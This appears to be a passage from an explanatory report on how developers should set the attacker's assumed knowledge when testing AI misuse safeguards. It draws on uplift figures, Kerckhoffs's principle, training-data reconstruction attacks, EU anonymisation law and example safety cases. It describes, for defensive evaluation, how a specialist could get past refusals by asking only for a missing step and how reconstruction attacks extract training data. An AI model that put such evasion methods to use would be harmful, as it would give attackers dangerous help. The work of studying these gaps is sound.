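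| Attacker | No model | Model helps with every step | Model helps only with the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.00096 |
| Specialist | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With full help, the novice's chance of success rises 243-fold to about 8 per cent, while the specialist's triples to almost 50 per cent. As with the leakage score, a company that looks only at the relative improvement can overlook the attacker who is more likely to succeed.

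The refusals cut the novice's chance of success by almost 99 per cent but make no difference to the specialist. A company that tested only novices could correctly report that its safeguard had nearly eliminated the danger from novices. It would also need a very large trial to measure the remaining danger from them, because it could expect only about one success among 1,000 such novices.

The order of the steps does not matter here, but the model helps a specialist only if it will answer the question about the step he lacks. If he lacked one of the four refused steps, his chance would stay at 0.16. Among five specialists who each lack a different step, the model would help only one, and their average chance would be about 0.23. Refusals therefore give some protection against specialists as a group, but the one the model helps does as well as he would if it had no safeguards.

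In real tasks, a person who is good at four steps may be able to work out the fifth, and a novice who gets help with one step may learn something useful for the next. A model could also help the specialist do better on a step they already know.

### The case for testing novices

Companies have good reasons to start with novices. There are far more of them, and Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as

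number of attempts × chance of success × harm from each success

In the example, full help adds 0.077 to a novice's chance of success and 0.33 to a specialist's. If each success does the same harm, novices account for more of the added harm than specialists once they make more than about four attempts for each specialist attempt. That seems likely, since few people have a specialist's training.

Experts also need less help. Someone who knew all five steps would succeed 77 per cent of the time without a model. The model in the example would add nothing, so a company that studied only such experts would find no uplift. The specialist who gains most knows slightly less than this, and the word "expert" in a safety framework could describe either person.

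Both arguments are strongest when a company is deciding whether a model needs safeguards. Once the model refuses to help with the first four steps, it raises a novice's chance of success by only 0.00064, but it still raises the chance by 0.33 for the specialist who lacks the fifth step. Novices would then have to make about 500 attempts for every attempt by such a specialist to add as much harm. As a safeguard gets better at stopping novices, people who know more account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

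The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI do not clearly cover this specialist. For known weapons, both companies ask whether a model helps people with a basic technical background. They consider more capable attackers mainly for novel weapons. A model that gave novices little help, but supplied the one step a trained person lacked to make a known weapon, could stay below all four thresholds. Other developers describe a wider range of attackers. James Zhang found that Microsoft's framework mentions people with a general scientific education and experts with PhDs, and that Meta's includes low-, moderate- and high-skilled attackers.

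The gap matters less for a model that has already crossed the threshold for novices, because a company's filters then apply to specialists too. But those filters will stop the specialist in the example only if they also block the harmless-looking question about the fifth step.

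## How should an evaluation set the attacker's knowledge?

A company that tests its safeguards only on novices assumes that the attacker knows little, but a specialist may get much more from the same model. The company could instead assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret, limit the attacker's knowledge to what a real person could find out, or test several attackers who know different amounts.

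### Everything except the secret

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Only the key, which an army can easily change, has to stay secret. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle and still follow it, because a method that thousands of people use rarely stays secret for long.

For an AI safeguard, the principle means assuming that the attacker knows how the developer filtered the data or trained the model to refuse. This also makes testing more efficient, because testers don't have to spend weeks finding out how a filter works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can.

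*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows much more. He has the model's weights, the training method and every training record except one, which he tries to reconstruct. With simple models such as logistic regression, he can usually calculate it exactly. Training stops when the changes that the records would make to the weights cancel out, so the missing record's change must be equal and opposite to the others' combined change. The attack works whether or not the model has memorised its data.

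Neural networks have no such formula, so the attacker trains his own models, each on the known data plus a different image. He then trains another network to reconstruct the added image from a model's weights, and applies it to the real model. The attack worked on small networks that classify handwritten digits or photographs, even when the training data included 50,000 other photographs.

Balle and colleagues accept that this attacker is unrealistic. They use him because a defence that stops him will also stop anyone who knows less, since he could always ignore his extra knowledge. But this reasoning applies to what the attacker knows at the end, which may differ from how much he learned from the model. As with Ada and Byron, a less informed attacker can learn more, so testers should measure both the attacker's gain and his final success.

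This attacker defeats almost every safeguard. Suppose he has narrowed the missing record down to two candidates. If training involves no randomness, he can train one model with each candidate and see which one matches the real model. Every useful model trained without randomness therefore fails the test, even if it would reveal very little to anyone else.

The same assumption is even harder to meet for dangerous knowledge, because a company would have to withhold any harmless fact that an expert might lack. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that overcautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

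### What a real person could find out

EU and UK data protection law uses a more realistic standard. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person in them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on cost, time and available technology, and the risk of identification does not have to be zero.

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone. This intruder uses the internet, public records and AI chatbots, and asks people who may know more. If the data are valuable, the organisation should also consider intruders with specialist skills or equipment. The guidance is under review after a change in the law in June 2025.

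The organisation also has to consider whom the intruder knows. An employee may recognise a colleague on long-term sick leave in absence figures that would mean nothing to a stranger. The ICO wants a reasonable basis for such concerns, and does not treat an educated guess as a disclosure even if it is right.

The same data can therefore be anonymous for one reader and not for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed this in September 2025, in a case about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments to Deloitte. The comments were pseudonymised, so Deloitte would need further information to identify who wrote them. Some of the people who had commented complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not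 told them about the transfer.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all cases, because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. It also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, not on what Deloitte, the recipient, could work out later.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, drew on this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which it adopted for consultation in July 2026. The guidelines offer two approaches. In the contextual approach, an organisation works out who might get the data and what each of them could do. In the simplified approach, it ignores these differences and asks whether anyone with the right information and tools could identify a person.

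The contextual approach may declare data anonymous because the organisation overlooked somebody's abilities. The simplified approach may lead it to protect data that no likely reader could use. The EDPB suggests combining them, for instance by starting with the simplified approach and examining any problems in context. Both approaches use the same three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of details in the data belongs to only one person.
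- No Linkage: nobody can match a record in the data to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that could affect his rights or interests and that general knowledge would not have revealed.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who form one team, earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The published total therefore fails the No Inference criterion under the simplified approach, but under the contextual approach it fails only for people who can get the internal report.

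This method allows useful releases that a worst-case test would forbid, and makes the organisation name the people it is worried about. But it is hard to decide whom to leave out. In another EDPB example, a research institute keeps a table of patients under strong security. A patient's friends might know enough to find his record, but the institute leaves them out of its assessment because a leak is unlikely to reach them. That is reasonable while the table is secured, but if the institute published it, his friends could read it. Anthropic's threat model for its usage-analysis tool also leaves out what relatives and colleagues know privately, although anyone can read the group descriptions the company has released.

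Realistic limits on the attacker's knowledge also go out of date. The ICO describes a public authority that releases statistics about a programme every year for three years and refuses in the fourth. By then the programme has fewer participants, a high-profile event has given people a reason to identify them, and press reports have added to what the public knows. An intruder could now do more with the figures, even though the authority's method has not changed. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification even easier, and recommends safety margins and regular reassessment.

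### Testing at several levels

Balle and colleagues also tried their attack with less information. The table shows the average squared error of the reconstructed images. They counted the attack as successful if this error was smaller than the error from picking the most similar image the attacker already had.

| What the attacker has | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, and the weights training started from | 0.009 | 0.005 |
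| Only the model's output scores, and the starting weights | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| All weights, but not the starting weights | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| For comparison: the most similar image he already had | 0.023 | 0.029 |

Hiding the final weights gave little protection, but hiding the starting weights defeated the attack, even when the attacker trained five million practice models on the digits. A developer who tested only the best-informed attacker would have missed the protection that hiding the starting weights gives. The developer would also need to know when that protection disappears. Many models start from one that anyone can download, so the attacker has their starting weights.

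Results at several levels can also show that a weak guarantee is enough for some purposes. Balle and colleagues prove that if a developer trains a model with differential privacy,

chance of a successful reconstruction ≤ κ × e^ε

Here κ is an attacker's best chance of success without seeing the model. Suppose ε is 5, so that e^ε is about 148. For an attacker who has narrowed a diagnosis down to ten equally likely possibilities, κ is 0.1 and the formula gives no limit. For an attacker who starts with a one in a billion chance of reconstructing a whole record, the limit is about one in 6.7 million. In the paper's experiments on digits, even a large ε stopped the attack with a negligible loss of accuracy.

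Someone still has to decide which level of attacker knowledge matters. Balle and colleagues call the choice of what counts as a successful reconstruction "a policy question", since a blurred picture may do no harm unless a car's number plate is readable. Choosing the attacker's level of knowledge is a policy question too. A company could cite the third row of the table to call its model safe, while a critic could cite the first row to disagree. Choosing the attacker before the test, as James Zhang proposes, would make it harder to pick a convenient row afterwards. Testing more levels also costs more, especially in uplift trials, which need new participants for each level.

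How much the attacker should be assumed to know depends on the kind of knowledge. Testers should assume that the attacker knows the safeguard's method, because a developer cannot count on keeping it secret and telling the testers takes little effort. For facts, tools and expertise, they should start with the best-informed attacker they consider realistic and then test one who knows somewhat more. If the second attacker does much better, the safety claim depends heavily on how much knowledge the testers assumed, and the developer should report both results.

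### When the secret is dangerous knowledge

Privacy methods need some changes before developers can apply them to dangerous knowledge. Under the No Inference criterion, the EDPB ignores anything a reader could have learned from general knowledge. The statement "Green is a popular colour" may lead someone to guess that Connor likes green, but it reveals nothing about Connor in particular. Dangerous scientific facts are general knowledge too, and many are already public, so this exemption would excuse almost any answer a model gave. So a developer has to measure whether the model makes those facts easier to find, combine or use.

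Uncertain answers can also be more useful to someone planning an attack than to someone trying to identify a person. In one EDPB example, someone infers salaries from a dataset and gets one employee's right but cannot tell which, and the EDPB does not count this as a failure. But an attacker who gets ten versions of a malicious program from a model can run them and keep the one that works.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) generally assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence that they won't. This assumption is of little use against someone building a weapon who has already decided to break the law.

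The court's point that the answer depends on who holds the data does carry over. A reply that means nothing to a novice may supply a specialist's missing step. The attention to time, cost and effort also carries over, but it raises the question of the attacker's motivation. The EDPB warns organisations against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to demonstrate and may change. Clymer and colleagues must account for motivation because their method depends on how long attackers will keep trying.

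### Arguing that safeguards are enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example safety case for an imaginary AI assistant with refusal training, filters, identity checks and account bans. The assistant's developer first pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes them. Experts then estimate how long attackers are willing to spend and how their chance of success grows with that time.

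The two parts fit together in one equation:

chance with safeguards after (t + E) days = chance without safeguards after t days

E is the time the attacker spends getting past the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs answers to 200 requests and could finish in 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, he needs 80 days for the same chance of success. If only one novice in ten would persist that long, the safeguards prevent most of the harm.

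An attacker who already knows more needs fewer answers and so loses less time. If the 60 days are spread evenly over the 200 requests, a specialist who needs only five answers loses a day and a half. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. Their example depends on the claim that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer would need separate evidence about specialists.

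They also discuss what the testers should know. A tester who has seen the right answers can tell when the model is wrong and try again, as a specialist might. One who hasn't may accept a false answer, as a novice might. Clymer and colleagues describe three options:

- The testers don't know the answers, and lose points for submitting wrong ones. This is the most realistic test of a novice.
- The testers don't know the answers but can submit as many as they like, up to one every five minutes. The example uses this option.
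- The testers know the answers in advance. This is the most cautious option.

The first two become less reliable when a company repeats its tests, because testers remember answers from earlier rounds. The company then has to find new testers or new questions, or accept that it is testing against a better-informed attacker.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out a more general process. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then justify why all this is sufficient. The institute considers it valuable to include in the first step the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them. It also encourages developers to have outsiders gather or check the evidence.

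Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so its risk estimates are only as good as the experts' guesses. Its main value is that critics can see each guess and dispute it.

### What a test report should state

The evidence on the five safeguards suggests a minimum list of what developers should report about the attacker in each test:

- What he holds. This includes facts about the target, published papers, other datasets, training in the subject and knowledge of the safeguard.
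- Which other models he can use, including earlier versions of the same one.
- How many questions he can ask, from how many accounts, and how many tries he gets at each.
- Whether he can retrain the model, and if so with what kind of text, how much of it and for how many steps.
- When the developer will review these assumptions. The ICO's reasons for a new assessment include new attacks, new datasets and new recipients. For a model, a new fine-tuning service or a stronger open-weight rival should also count.

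Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list attackers ranging from ordinary users to insiders with access to model versions, and note that a person may start with one kind of access and later gain another. They also say privacy tests should specify where the private information is, because a defence that protects the weights does not protect a secret in the model's instructions or a connected database.

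Consider the claim "the model lacks this knowledge". In the terms of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, this is an "inability" argument, that a system cannot cause harm because it does not have the capability. As it stands, nobody can test it, because it leaves out who tried to get the knowledge and how. With invented figures, a testable version might read:

> We retrained the model on up to 100 million tokens of related text that did not contain the answers. It then scored at most 28 per cent on 1,000 unpublished questions with four options each. We also tested trained biologists who had the relevant papers, our previous model and the best open-weight model of December 2026. Their scores improved by at most 3 percentage points when they could also ask this model 500 questions each. We will repeat both tests by June 2027, or sooner if we release the weights or a stronger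 open-weight model appears.

The first test checks for hidden knowledge. A model that guessed every answer would score between about 22 and 28 per cent in 19 tests out of 20, so a score of 28 per cent could come from guessing alone. With only 100 questions, the range would widen to about 17 to 33 per cent, and a fair amount of knowledge could go undetected. The second test covers users who supply the missing text themselves, so a model trained on filtered data could pass the first test and still fail the second.

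Neither test covers an attacker with enough text to teach the model the subject from scratch. According to James Zhang, the computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The rewritten claim is consistent with this because it describes which attempts failed and leaves readers to judge whether a stronger attempt would succeed.

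The promise to repeat the tests is most useful when the company can act on the results. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards and found that risk took three months to pass the limit they had set, which would leave time for a company that responds within one month. That delay depends on their example figures and would be much shorter for an attacker who needs only a few days. A developer who plans to release a model's weights could not withdraw them afterward, so it should test against the knowledge and tools attackers are likely to have several years after release.
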